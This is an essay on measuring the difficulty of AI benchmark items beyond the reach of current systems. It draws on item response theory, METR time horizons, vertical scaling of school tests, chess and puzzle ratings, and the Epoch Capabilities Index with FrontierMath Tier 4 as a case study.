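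A correlation of 0.40 is useful for sorting a large batch of new tasks but poor for estimating how difficult the hardest ones are. If predictions and difficulties both follow bell curves, an item three standard deviations harder than average would be predicted, on average, to be only about half a standard deviation harder (0.40² × 3 = 0.48). With a correlation of 0.23, the prediction would average only 0.16 standard deviations above the mean. Unsolved items are mostly hard, so predictions would nearly always underestimate their difficulty.

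A gap between predicted and fitted difficulty can also reveal a broken item. In an audit, OpenAI flagged one SWE-bench Verified task, django-14725, for missing information. Agents solved it 9% of the time, which put its fitted difficulty 1.46 standard deviations above the benchmark's average. Krsteski and Meyer predicted 0.05. But a sound problem would produce the same gap if its difficulty weren't apparent from its text.

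### Judged demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 rubrics for rating what an item demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each rubric describes levels from 0 to 5+, with three examples per level. GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with a consensus among human raters on a sample of 900. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(l − 1) succeeds on an item at level l, so about one in 10,000 succeeds at level 5.

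The demand level replaces the fitted difficulty b, so an item can have a level before any system attempts it. A model's ability on a demand is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only items whose other demands are no higher. For example, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. Unlike an IRT ability, that number would not change if the study included other models.

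The scale is weakest at the top. The label 5+ covers everything from level 5 upward, the collection has very few good items there, and the best models still solve a fair share of them. Zhou and colleagues report some abilities above 5. To fit each curve, they added an artificial point with no successes at level 20 and gave it half the total weight, so any estimate above 5 depends partly on where they put that point.

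They propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10+, for items that now get 5+. The link to human success rates would run out at about the same place. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define an item's level as

L = −log_B(p)

where p is the share of the world's population that would succeed and B is a base that they estimate for each demand. With B = 10, an item that only one of the world's roughly eight billion people could solve is at level 9.9. If nobody could solve it, p is zero and the level is infinite. A judge could still assign level 12 from the wording of a rubric, but no share of people would correspond to it.

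Even level 5 is hard to check by counting successes. Under this definition one person in 100,000 succeeds, so finding ten of them would take about a million test-takers. Romero and colleagues instead start from school and reasoning test results and ask a language model to estimate what share of the world's population would succeed.

A judge also has to understand the item. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, some disagreements among human raters came from very hard items outside their expertise. Language models can misjudge much easier material. In *Estimating Exam Item Difficulty with LLMs*, Brant, Kühn and Pang (2026) had ten models rate 1,031 questions from Brazil's national high-school exam and compared the ratings with difficulties fitted to students' answers. The best models ranked the questions moderately well but systematically underestimated their difficulty. On a research problem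 that neither people nor AI systems can solve, a judge may not even recognise which skills the solution needs.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the levels predict success. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, which averages many decision trees, on the 18 levels and a measure of how easily the answer could be guessed. The average AUC was 0.84 on random held-out items, 0.81 on held-out tasks and 0.75 on held-out benchmarks. A similar predictor using embeddings fell from about 0.8 to 0.48, no better than guessing. They also compared predicted success rates with actual ones, which, unlike AUC, shows whether the predictions are too high or too low. On held-out benchmarks, the two differed by about four percentage points on average.

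The predictions got worse for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, with the AUC dropping from 0.85 on random items to 0.71 on held-out benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of extremely difficult items. Since o1 solved 84% of the collection, the data contain little evidence about items far beyond its ability.

### Human working time

METR, a research organisation that tests how well AI agents carry out long tasks, uses the time an expert needs as the difficulty itself. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR has experts complete the tasks and then fits a logistic curve for each AI model, relating its chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. If t is the human time for a task and h is the time at which the curve crosses 50%, the curve can be written as

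ln(odds of success) = β(ln h − ln t)

Here h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. In IRT terms, ln h is the solver's ability and ln t is the item's difficulty. Steepness varies by solver rather than by item, as it does in the 2PL, so tasks have the same order of difficulty for every solver. Two tasks that each take an expert four hours count as equally hard, even if AI models usually solve one and fail the other. But a task that no AI system solves still has a finite difficulty, as long as a person has finished it.

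A model with a horizon of two hours and β = 1 has odds of success of h/t, so it succeeds on 20% of eight-hour tasks and about 5% of 40-hour tasks. If a model with the same two-hour horizon were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every hour, each additional two hours of work would halve its chance of success, and the figures would be 6% and one in a million. Measurements near the horizon would hardly distinguish the two curves.

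METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* estimates time horizons from more than a hundred software tasks, which are now nearly too easy to measure the newest systems. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a secondary source, lists horizons of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at the upper end of what the tasks can measure. The horizon of a system that succeeds on nearly every task is poorly determined, as is the difficulty of an item that nearly every system fails.

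METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that the estimates are becoming more sensitive to analysis choices. Correcting a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme, cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) finds that horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019, so a 20% cut equals about two months of progress.

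Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, work in the opposite direction and infer the human time from a fitted difficulty. They fitted a 2PL model to results on METR's 170 timed tasks and on four other benchmarks, covering software engineering, machine-learning competitions, professional work and computer security. About half of the possible pairs of model and task had a result. On METR's tasks, they found that each additional unit of b multiplied the human time by 2.26:

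ln(human time) = 0.82 × b + constant

The line accounted for 81% of the variation in log time (R² = 0.81). Large errors are still possible because METR's tasks range from single computer actions to research engineering. If the standard deviation of ln(human time) were 2.5, for example, a typical error would be a factor of three.

Liu and colleagues justify a straight line by arguing that ability and the logarithm of the time horizon have both grown steadily over the years, so each must be a linear function of the other. This is a reason to expect a straight line over the range that AI systems have already covered, but not beyond it.

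They then checked the line on two benchmarks whose human times they had not used. SWE-bench Verified sorts its tasks into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over four hours, and the predicted times rose from band to band. On Cybench, a set of security puzzles that records how long the first human solver took, 92% of the predictions were within a factor of two, although R² was only 0.45. When Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated the Cybench times from the task descriptions, their estimates were consistently too high.

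In both checks, only the human times were new, because the 2PL fit already included AI results on these tasks. Liu and colleagues left out every Cybench task that no model had solved because they thought its difficulty estimate would be unreliable. BRIDGE therefore can't supply the difficulty of an unsolved item.

The link between difficulty and human time also looks weaker in a broader sample. Krsteski and Meyer repeated the exercise on 1,676 tasks and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on held-out tasks. The average error was 0.86 in log minutes, which is a factor of 2.4 if the logarithms are natural.

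An analyst who knows the human time for an unsolved item could predict b by inverting the BRIDGE equation, which gives 2.8 units of b for each tenfold increase in time. Regressing b on log time instead gives only 2.3 units, because the slopes of the two regressions (log time on b, and b on log time) multiply to R² rather than 1. For a task that takes people 1,000 times as long as another, the two methods predict gaps in b of 8.5 and 6.9 units.

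The number of logits per unit of b also varies between benchmarks. Liu and colleagues report a discrimination of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, the benchmark of professional work. The same increase in human time therefore lowers the log-odds of success more than three times as much on METR's tasks as on GDPval.

### Why random held-out items are too easy a test

Testing a formula on randomly held-out items measures only how well it interpolates, because those items cover the same range of difficulty as the training items. The formula can do well on this test and still be bad at predicting the difficulty of items harder than any in the training data, which requires extrapolation.

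Suppose 100 training items have values of x with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Average difficulty at each x follows a slight curve, x + 0.1x², and individual items vary around it with a standard deviation of one logit. An analyst who fits a straight line will get roughly x + 0.1.

| x | True average difficulty | Straight-line prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |
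| 2 | 2.4 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| 4 | 5.6 | 4.1 | −1.5 |
| 6 | 9.6 | 6.1 | −3.5 |

On random held-out items, the typical error is 1.01 logits for the line and 1.00 for the true curve, so the test can't distinguish them. At x = 6, however, the line is 3.5 logits too low. The usual formula for the standard error of a prediction gives only about 1.2 logits there, because it assumes that the true relationship is linear.

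The choice of prediction method also matters. A random forest cannot predict a difficulty above that of the hardest training item, because it averages values from its training data. When Krsteski and Meyer compared methods, the random forest had the highest rank correlation on random held-out tasks (0.48) but the lowest on held-out benchmarks (0.13). Plain linear regression scored 0.45 on the tasks and 0.30 on the benchmarks. Results varied widely between held-out benchmarks, so the comparison on them is uncertain.

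None of the tests described here involved training on easier items and then predicting the difficulty of the hardest ones. Truong and colleagues held out random questions. Ge and colleagues, Krsteski and Meyer, and Zhou and colleagues also held out whole benchmarks, which tests whether a formula works on new kinds of task, but many of those tasks may be no harder than the training items. Liu and colleagues predict some times of up to 64 hours but have no exact human times to compare them with. METR's curves have a similar gap, because when a system's horizon is close to the length of the longest tasks, the data cover only the part of the curve where the system usually succeeds.

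Researchers could run the missing test on existing data by removing the strongest systems, so that items only those systems had solved become unsolved. They would fit the difficulties and the prediction formula to the remaining systems' results, predict the difficulty of the newly unsolved items, and compare the predictions with the difficulties implied by the removed systems' results. The test needs several strong systems, or many runs of one, because tasks that a single system solved in one run each, such as the 66 that only GPT-6 Astra solved in AutoformBench, all get the same difficulty. It would also cover only difficulties just above the training range.

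### Items that nobody finishes

The time a human needs for an item can be measured only if somebody finishes it. If ten experts each give up after 100 hours, we learn only that 100 hours were not enough for them. An average over only the people who finish leaves out such failed attempts. If one expert finishes in 20 hours and the other nine give up after 100, that average is 20 hours.

More time may not help either, because a person who lacks a key idea can fail after 1,000 hours as surely as after 100. An item that takes a person a long time is also not necessarily hard for a machine. Multiplying two 10,000-digit numbers by the school method takes 100 million single-digit products. At one per second, a person would need about 28,000 hours, while a computer needs a fraction of a second. Zhou and colleagues treat the volume of work, which grows with the logarithm of the time, as a separate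 demand from reasoning.

The BRIDGE equation nevertheless gives a time for any difficulty. An item ten units of b above a one-hour task gets about 3,500 hours, or nearly two working years. At 14 units, the time exceeds 80,000 hours, the length of a 40-year career, so it is unrealistic as a literal estimate of one person's working time.

A figure of 80,000 hours could instead describe the total labour of a team, such as 40 people working for a year. But this works only if the task can be divided among them, and METR did not time teams of that size.

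It is safest to read the extrapolated time as a label for how hard an item is for AI systems. An item at 80,000 hours is as hard for the AI systems in the data as human tasks of that length would be, if such tasks existed and the line relating difficulty to human working time stayed straight. The same applies to a time horizon calculated from an index of AI capability. Under this reading, the number contains no more information than b, and it doesn't show that any person could solve the item, however long they worked.

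## Carrying a scale upward through overlapping tests and opponents

Formulas that predict difficulty from text or working time have to extrapolate to reach the hardest items. Psychometricians can also extend a scale by linking, which puts results from different tests or groups of solvers on one scale using the items they share. No group has to cover the whole range. If weak and middling solvers share some items, and middling and strong solvers share harder ones, then the weakest and strongest solvers can be placed on the same scale even if they have no items in common.

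### Linking one group to the next

Briggs, in *Vertical Scaling and Growth Using mirt*, works through an example with simulated pupils in grades 3 to 6. Each grade has 1,000 pupils and a test of 20 items, and neighbouring grades share ten items. The linking goes as follows:

1. Fit the Rasch model to each grade separately. Each fit puts the average ability of its own grade at zero, so the result is four scales with different zeros.
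2. Take the ten items that grades 3 and 4 share, and subtract their average difficulty on the grade 4 scale from their average difficulty on the grade 3 scale. The items look easier on the grade 4 scale because the pupils there are stronger. The difference is 0.82 logits.
3. Add 0.82 to every ability and difficulty on the grade 4 scale, which puts both grades on the grade 3 scale.
4. Do the same for grades 4 and 5, where the shift is 0.57, and for grades 5 and 6, where it is 0.40. The three shifts add up to 1.78, which is how far the average grade 6 pupil is above the average grade 3 pupil.

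The true distance in the simulation was 1.8 logits. The chained estimate was so close because the simulated data follow the Rasch model exactly and every shared item is equally hard for students of the same ability in either grade.

If discrimination can vary, the two scales may also have different units, and the link needs a multiplier A as well as a shift B:

ability on the lower scale = A × ability on the upper scale + B

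Analysts can also fit all the groups at once, which psychometricians call concurrent calibration. Briggs got almost the same distance with this method. It removes the separate linking steps, but one statistical model must then hold over the whole range, and the shared items are still the only connection between the groups.

### How errors build up along a chain

Suppose each group has 45 solvers, neighbouring groups are two logits apart, and they share ten items that lie midway between them. If every solver attempts every shared item once, each item's difficulty has a standard error of about 0.34 logits in each group. The shift between the two groups' scales is the average of the ten differences between these estimates, so its standard error is about 0.15. If the errors in different links are independent, their variances add, and six links have a total standard error of √6 × 0.15, or about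 0.37 logits, which is small for a chain that covers 12 logits.

Errors in the same direction build up much faster. If every link is 0.15 logits too short, six links are 0.9 too short.

Errors in the unit multiply from link to link. An analyst might estimate A with a regression line that predicts the shared items' lower-scale difficulties from their upper-scale difficulties. Random error in the upper-scale difficulties flattens this line. If the true difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 logits and each estimate has a standard error of a third of a logit, the estimate of A is about 5% too low. After six links, one logit at the top of the chain becomes 0.95⁶, or about 0.74, of a logit on the bottom scale. If the shared items are midway between the groups, the 12 logits come out as about 10.3. This bias is more than four times the random error of 0.37, and it grows as more groups are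 added at the top.

A change of unit is hard to detect when two scales share few solvers. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, compared seven AI systems that have time horizons on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of METR's measure. On a logarithmic scale, the slope of the new horizons against the old was 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39, so a doubling of the old horizon corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase in the new one. Costa calculates that an 80% chance of detecting a 10% change of unit would require about 31 shared systems. Detecting a 5% change would require roughly four times as many, and few benchmarks share that many systems with their successors.

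### What school testing found

American states have built long chains of this kind to follow pupils from grade to grade, a practice known as vertical scaling. *A Meta-Analysis of Growth Trends from Vertically Scaled Assessments* (Dadey and Briggs, 2012) combines results from 16 states. Average growth in reading fell from 0.55 standard deviations between grades 3 and 4 to 0.29 between grades 7 and 8, and in mathematics it fell from 0.53 to 0.33. Older children may learn more slowly, but the scales could also produce a slowdown.

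Reading growth between grades 7 and 8 also varied by state, from 0 to 0.66 standard deviations. In two states, linking gave one grade a lower average than the grade below it, and the states moved the higher grade's scores to fit a smooth curve. Dadey and Briggs point out that if such adjustments are legitimate, a test maker could produce any pattern of growth, and only the order of the scores would have meaning. They found another suspected fault, a spread of scores that shrinks from grade to grade, only to a limited extent in reading and hardly at all in mathematics.

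Differences between states might come from their schools or their tests. Briggs, Weeks and Wiley (2008), in *Vertical Scaling in Value-Added Models for Student Learning*, removed that ambiguity by scaling the same Colorado reading results in eight defensible ways, combining two kinds of item model, two ways of linking and two ways of estimating ability. Average growth ranged from 0.27 to 0.45 logits a year. The item model made the most difference. Growth was at least 0.35 on every scale that let discrimination and guessing vary, and below 0.30 on every scale that held discrimination equal. Part of this gap is a difference in units, since it narrowed when they divided growth by the spread of scores.

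Growth slowed on all eight scales, from between 0.3 and 0.5 standard deviations in the first step to between 0.06 and 0.14 in the last. This agreement is not reassuring, because the scales share assumptions about the shape of the success curve. Bolt, Deng and Lee (2014), in *IRT Model Misspecification and Measurement of Growth in Vertical Scaling*, simulated items whose curves differ slightly from the standard ones. The misfit looked negligible, but linking with the standard models produced an artificial slowdown like the one in real data.

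The choice of shared items affects how much growth the scale shows. Student, Briggs and Davis (2025), in *Growth across Grades and Common Item Grade Alignment in Vertical Scaling*, linked mathematics results for grades 3 to 7 using items from the upper grade of each pair, then items from the lower grade, then a mixture. Growth looked much larger with the upper-grade items, which also seemed more likely to break the assumption that an item is equally hard for both grades. A plausible reason is that only the older pupils have been taught the material. The same could happen with AI systems if the shared items come from a new benchmark that developers of the newer systems had in mind during training.

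There is also good evidence for linking, at least for tests with plenty of data. Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*, linked four successive quarters of the Duolingo English Test, each with tens of thousands of items and hundreds of thousands of test-takers. They discarded shared items with unstable estimates, then repeatedly removed the 10% of items that fitted the link worst. They also repeated the link for 200 random draws from the range of plausible difficulties, so that the final estimates included uncertainty about the link. The linked difficulties correlated at 0.998 with those from a single fit to all the data, and typically differed from them by 0.13.

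This shows that careful linking can reproduce a pooled fit. It doesn't show that the pooled fit has equal units, because both use the same success curve. Linking successive quarters of one test is also easier than linking groups of very different ability. An adaptive test can supply more overlap between such groups. The one described in NWEA's *MAP Growth Technical Report 2025* (2025) gives strong pupils items from above their grade and weak pupils items from below it, so pupils in neighbouring grades answer many of the same items.

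### Chess engines above every human

Chess extends its rating scale beyond human players through a chain of opponents instead of test items. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½. That score corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, although six games are far too few to fix the number. In 2006 Deep Fritz beat a later champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2, which corresponds to 120 points. After that, programmers could learn little about which engine was better from games against people, because the engines won nearly all of them. Testers rated new engines by their results against older ones, and the ratings kept rising.

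Engine lists now rate the best programs at around 3600, while the highest official human rating is Magnus Carlsen's 2882, from 2014. Taken at face value, the gap means that Carlsen at his peak would score about 1.6% against such an engine. That figure comes from a chain of engine-against-engine results and the Elo curve, with hardly any games between humans and engines to support it.

Human and engine ratings can also become less comparable over time. The Swedish Chess Computer Association originally set the level of its engine list with games between computers and Swedish tournament players. Without new games of that kind, the list has no fixed level relative to human ratings, because games between engines determine only the differences between their ratings.

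Human ratings also change. In March 2024 the international chess federation, FIDE, raised every rating below 2000 by 40% of its distance from 2000, to counter years of deflation. Two players who had been 100 points apart in that range were 60 points apart the next day, though neither had changed in strength. An engine list tied to those players before the change would no longer match the human scale.

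Draws cause a different problem. The Elo system counts a draw as half a point, and strong engines draw most of their games from the normal starting position. Suppose one engine wins 3% of its games against another, loses 1% and draws the rest. It scores 51%, which puts it 7 Elo points ahead. If we count only the decisive games, it wins three for every loss and is 191 Elo points ahead.

Testers therefore often start engine games from positions that favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. If the same engine then wins 35%, loses 15% and draws 50%, it scores 60% and leads by 70 points. So the gap between two engines can be 7, 70 or 191 points, depending on how the tester sets up and counts the games. Playing more games would make each figure more precise but wouldn't bring the figures together. And if chess is a draw with best play, as most experts believe, a perfect player might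 only draw against today's best engines from the starting position, in which case its rating from those games would be no higher than theirs.

### Chess puzzles and contest problems

Lichess puzzles have no draws, since a player either solves a puzzle or fails. Lichess had about 5.4 million puzzles in October 2025 and rates them with Glicko-2, a relative of Elo that also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The solutions come from a chess engine, so a puzzle can have a reliable solution even if no player finds it.

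Players attempt the hardest puzzles relatively rarely. *Analysing the 125,262 puzzles in the lichess puzzle set* (2018) covers a much smaller early collection, in which ratings ran from 767 to 2926, but 90% of the puzzles that players attempted were rated below 2000.

Under a simple Elo rule, the rating of a puzzle that everybody fails keeps rising. Each failed attempt adds K times the player's predicted chance of success, where K is a constant that sets the size of the steps. If K is 20 and the puzzle starts level with its players, it is about 820 points above them after 1,000 failures and about 1,220 above after 10,000. Ten times as many failures add 400 points, the same amount they add to the lower bound for any unsolved item, so the puzzle's rating mostly reflects how many people have tried it.

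Even well-tested puzzles change rating over time. SayChess' *Are Chess Improvers Causing a Lichess Tactic Rating Deflation* compared ratings from December 2021 with later ones for more than 1,000 much-played puzzles. Puzzles between 1000 and 1200 had risen slightly, most bands above 1400 had fallen, and those near 1550 had lost about 125 points. One puzzle with over 220,000 attempts had dropped from 1515 to 899, then jumped to 1264 the day after SayChess published the comparison, although the position itself never changed. Players may have improved, some may have cheated, and Lichess had begun to let them practise puzzles by theme, which gives away what to look for. SayChess could not separate these causes. Any of them is a problem for linking, because when a shared item's difficulty shifts, every estimate that depends on it shifts too.

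Codeforces rates a problem using only attempts made during the contest. Contestants choose which problems to attempt, so a low number of successes does not necessarily mean that a problem is hard. One commenter on the announcement of the ratings complained that a problem deserving about 1500 was rated 2500 because few contestants read its long statement.

With very few solvers, the ratings can also err in the other direction and come out too low. galen_colin, a Codeforces user, reports that problems nobody solves during the contest are usually rated 3500, the site's maximum, but found one rated 2000 and another rated 1900. The apparent cause was a single user, rated below 2300, who starts with the hardest problem in a contest and was the first to solve both after the contest. *Bug in problem difficulty* (tibinyte, 2022) describes a similar case, in which a problem that no contestant solved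 was rated 2100 while another in the same contest was rated 3300. Codeforces corrected the 2100 rating.

The Rasch model would not make this mistake with complete data. If 1,000 contestants rated 2000 all attempt a problem and only one solves it, the problem's rating should be about 3200, no matter who solved it. That rating depends on the 999 failures, which a method based mainly on who succeeded discards. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) recalculated the difficulty of Codeforces problems from submission records and contestants' ratings using Glicko-2, which also estimates the uncertainty of each problem's rating.

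The maximum also hides differences, because every problem above it gets the same number, whether the best contestants usually solve it or never do. A commenter on galen_colin's post estimated that the runner-up in a top contest now performs at 3800 to 3900. Someone at 3900 has a 91% chance of solving a problem whose true difficulty is 3500, so the maximum is well within the human range.

### What every link needs

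A link is informative only if both groups sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the shared items. In the table, the groups again have 45 solvers each, and neighbouring groups share ten items midway between them, but fewer, longer links cover the same 12 logits.

| Number of links | Logits per link | Success rates of the two groups on shared items | Standard error per link | Standard error of the whole chain |
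|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 27% and 73% | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 4 | 12% and 88% | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 6 | 5% and 95% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 12 | 0.2% and 99.8% | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Three links work as well as six and leave fewer places for bias to enter. A single link fails, and its standard error of 1.3 is far too low, because on 89% of the shared items, all 45 solvers in the weaker group would fail, so those items have no finite difficulty on the lower scale. Badly chosen items cause similar problems even when the groups are close in ability. In the model behind *Group-Level Inference with Micro-Assessments* (2026), the error variance grows exponentially with the square of the distance between the items' difficulty and the group's ability.

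A link can also break when the stronger group succeeds on everything. Choi notes that test-takers with perfect scores have identical records, so no statistical model can tell them apart. AI benchmarks usually develop this problem. A new generation of systems solves nearly all the old items, while the previous generation solves almost none of the new ones. On AutoformBench, the link between GPT-6 Astra and the other eight models depended on the one task that Astra failed and another model solved.

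Researchers can repair such a gap if they still have access to systems of intermediate strength, or can make some by giving a strong system less time or fewer tools. They would have to check that the same items are hard for a weakened system as for a naturally weaker one. At the top of the chain, no stronger systems are available, so the scale extends only to the hardest items that the best available system sometimes solves. For the items it always fails, its failures give only a lower bound on difficulty.

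## Capability indices that combine many benchmarks

A capability index links successive generations of AI systems by fitting a single scale to dozens of benchmarks whose ranges of difficulty overlap. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results arrive. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind it. The method treats each benchmark as a single item and uses a model's overall score on it, from 0% to 100%, instead of its results on individual questions.

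### From scores to index points

The predicted score of a model on a benchmark is

score = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope and σ is the logistic curve. This is the 2PL with a score in place of a chance of success.

Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 possible scores. They had left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by least squares, which minimises the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, and added a penalty to discourage large values.

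This scale, like any 2PL scale, can be shifted and stretched without changing the predictions. To prevent that, Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, so its predicted score on WinoGrande is 1 / (1 + e^(−1.60)), or 83%. GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting has a capability of 2.65 and a predicted score of 93%. A benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 4 would separate the two models better, because GPT-4's predicted score would be 0.4% and GPT-5's would be 20%.

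For the public index, Epoch AI rescales the capabilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Ho and colleagues estimated their capabilities at 1.81 and 2.65, so one unit on that original scale equals about 24 index points. An index point corresponds to about 0.04 logits on WinoGrande and four times as many on a benchmark with a slope of 4, so no single factor converts index points into Elo points.

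### When the item is a whole benchmark

The difficulty D is the capability at which a model gets half of the available score, and a benchmark may contain no question of that difficulty. Suppose half of the questions have a difficulty of 0 logits and the other half 10. A model with a capability of 5 gets nearly all of the first half right and nearly all of the second half wrong, so the benchmark's difficulty is 5. A model with a capability of 7 scores only 52%. Knowing D would not help determine how hard the hardest questions are.

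The slope α differs from a single item's discrimination, because it also depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If every question follows the Rasch model and the difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the slope of the average score is approximately

1 / √(1 + s²/2.9)

It falls from 1 when all the questions are equally hard to 0.65 when s is 2 and 0.49 when s is 3. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes the resulting trade-off for designers, who can cover a wider range of capability by varying the difficulty of the questions but then measure it less precisely.

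Using one score per benchmark also makes the weights arbitrary. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight without adding any questions. Their fit gives a score on MMLU, which has about 16,000 questions, the same weight as a score on a test with 48 questions. If a model's true success rate on the smaller test is 10%, its score would typically be off by about four percentage points by chance.

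The curve also runs from 0% to 100%, although guessing and faulty questions can narrow the range of real scores. Ho and colleagues acknowledge both problems and note that D then marks the midpoint of the real curve instead of a score of 50%. Results on individual questions would avoid some of these difficulties, but they are not available for many benchmarks.

### Why barely solved benchmarks can look too hard

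In the original fit, the estimated difficulties of the hardest benchmarks were well above the capability of any model. Ho and colleagues warn that these estimates are probably somewhat too high. New benchmarks have few high scores, so most of their data lie on the flat lower part of the curve.

As with unsolved items in the 2PL, a steep slope with a lower difficulty then predicts almost the same scores as a shallow slope with a higher difficulty. Some of Epoch AI's results for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 show how much this matters. GPT-5 had an index value of 150 and scored 25%. o3 and GPT-5 mini both had index values of about 144, but o3 scored 10% and GPT-5 mini scored 20%. A logistic curve through the results for GPT-5 and o3 reaches 50% at an index value of 156, while one through the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini reaches it at 172. The leading models recently took more than a year to gain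 16 points. Fitting the curve to many models averages out some of the noise, but the difficulty estimate is still an extrapolation until a model scores above 50%.

Least squares makes the problem worse because it gives small scores little influence. Predicting 4% when the actual score is 2% is an error of 0.7 logits, and predicting 52% when it is 50% is an error of 0.08 logits. Both errors are two percentage points, so least squares weights them equally.

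None of this explains why the estimates would be too high rather than just uncertain, but the penalty might. Suppose the best model, at 2.65, scores 5% on a new benchmark, and the other scores are too low to affect the fit. If the true slope is 4.5, roughly what the FrontierMath scores of GPT-5 and o3 imply, the true difficulty is 3.3. But many other pairs of slope and difficulty predict 5%. If the penalty is proportional to the sum of their squares, the pair with the smallest penalty has a slope of about 2.3 and a difficulty of about 3.9. In the Rasch model, a prior centred on zero lowers the estimated difficulty of an unsolved item. Here the penalty also lowers the slope, and a shallower curve through the same 5% score reaches 50% at a higher capability, which raises the estimated difficulty.

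### FrontierMath Tier 4 as a test

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a natural test of the warning because it went from almost unsolved to almost fully solved in little more than a year. In July 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that o4-mini had the best score, 6.3%, and that most leading models scored 0%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later run in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. By then, all models combined had solved nine of the problems.

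OpenAI, which funded FrontierMath, had access to 28 of the 48 problems. But five of the eight problems that GPT-5 Pro solved in two runs were among the 20 that Epoch AI had withheld, so prior access doesn't explain its score. In September 2026, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised version of the tier.

Epoch AI does not appear to have published the tier's fitted difficulty at successive dates, so there is no direct record of whether it changed. In *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Epoch AI wrote that its first release did not show benchmark difficulties but that it planned to publish them. Ho and colleagues plotted difficulties for a single fit, in which Tier 4 was among the most difficult benchmarks.

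Tier 4's difficulty can be roughly reconstructed from two models' scores on it. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, o4-mini has an index value of 146.4 and GPT-5 Pro has 150.3. A logistic curve through their Tier 4 scores reaches 50% at an index value of 160. However, o4-mini's score of 6.3% represents only three solved problems. The table shows how the estimate would change if o4-mini had solved one problem more or fewer, and when Epoch AI's trend line for the leading models reaches each estimate.

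| Problems solved by o4-mini | Slope per index point | Difficulty of Tier 4 | Trend line reaches this difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.31 | 157 | January 2026 |
| 3 (actual result) | 0.20 | 160 | April 2026 |
| 4 | 0.12 | 167 | October 2026 |

One problem more or less could therefore shift the expected date of a 50% score by three to six months.

GPT-6 Astra's result removes the need to extrapolate. Astra has an index value of 169 and scored 97.6%. A curve through its score and GPT-5 Pro's reaches 50% at an index value of 157, which is the estimated difficulty. This estimate is much more stable, since it would be 158 if Astra had scored 95% and 156 if it had scored 99%.

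By this estimate, the difficulty of Tier 4 fell by about three points, from 160 to 157. A fall is consistent with the warning from Ho and colleagues, but either a single problem or the corrections to the tier could account for a change of that size. If all 19 of the problems that Epoch AI corrected or removed had been impossible to pass, the early success rates on the sound problems would have been about 10% for o4-mini and 20% for GPT-5 Pro. A curve through those rates also reaches 50% at 157, so the corrected early estimate would match the later one. The reconstruction is also slightly circular, because Tier 4 scores can affect the index values of the models that attempted it. Tier 4 is therefore good evidence that early difficulty estimates are imprecise, but only weak evidence that they are too high.

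### Checks on the scale

Ho and colleagues compared their capabilities with METR's time horizons. They fitted a line to a random 60% of the models that had both measures, and tested it on the remaining 40%. The resulting equation is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

The index accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (R² = 0.85). Most single benchmarks did worse, with a median R² of 0.62 among the 18 that had enough data. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon.

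The equation gives GPT-5 a horizon of about three hours. Each unit of capability multiplies the horizon by 40, so it doubles about every 4.5 index points. Epoch AI gave a similar figure at the index's launch, roughly five points per doubling.

A high R² is to be expected here, because any two measures that rise steadily over the same years will be strongly correlated. It also doesn't show whether the line holds beyond the models in the data. For example, Claude Fable 5.2 has an index value of 174, which corresponds to a horizon of about 125 hours under the equation but about 85 hours at five points per doubling. METR's tasks can measure horizons only up to about 16 hours, so they can't show which figure is closer.

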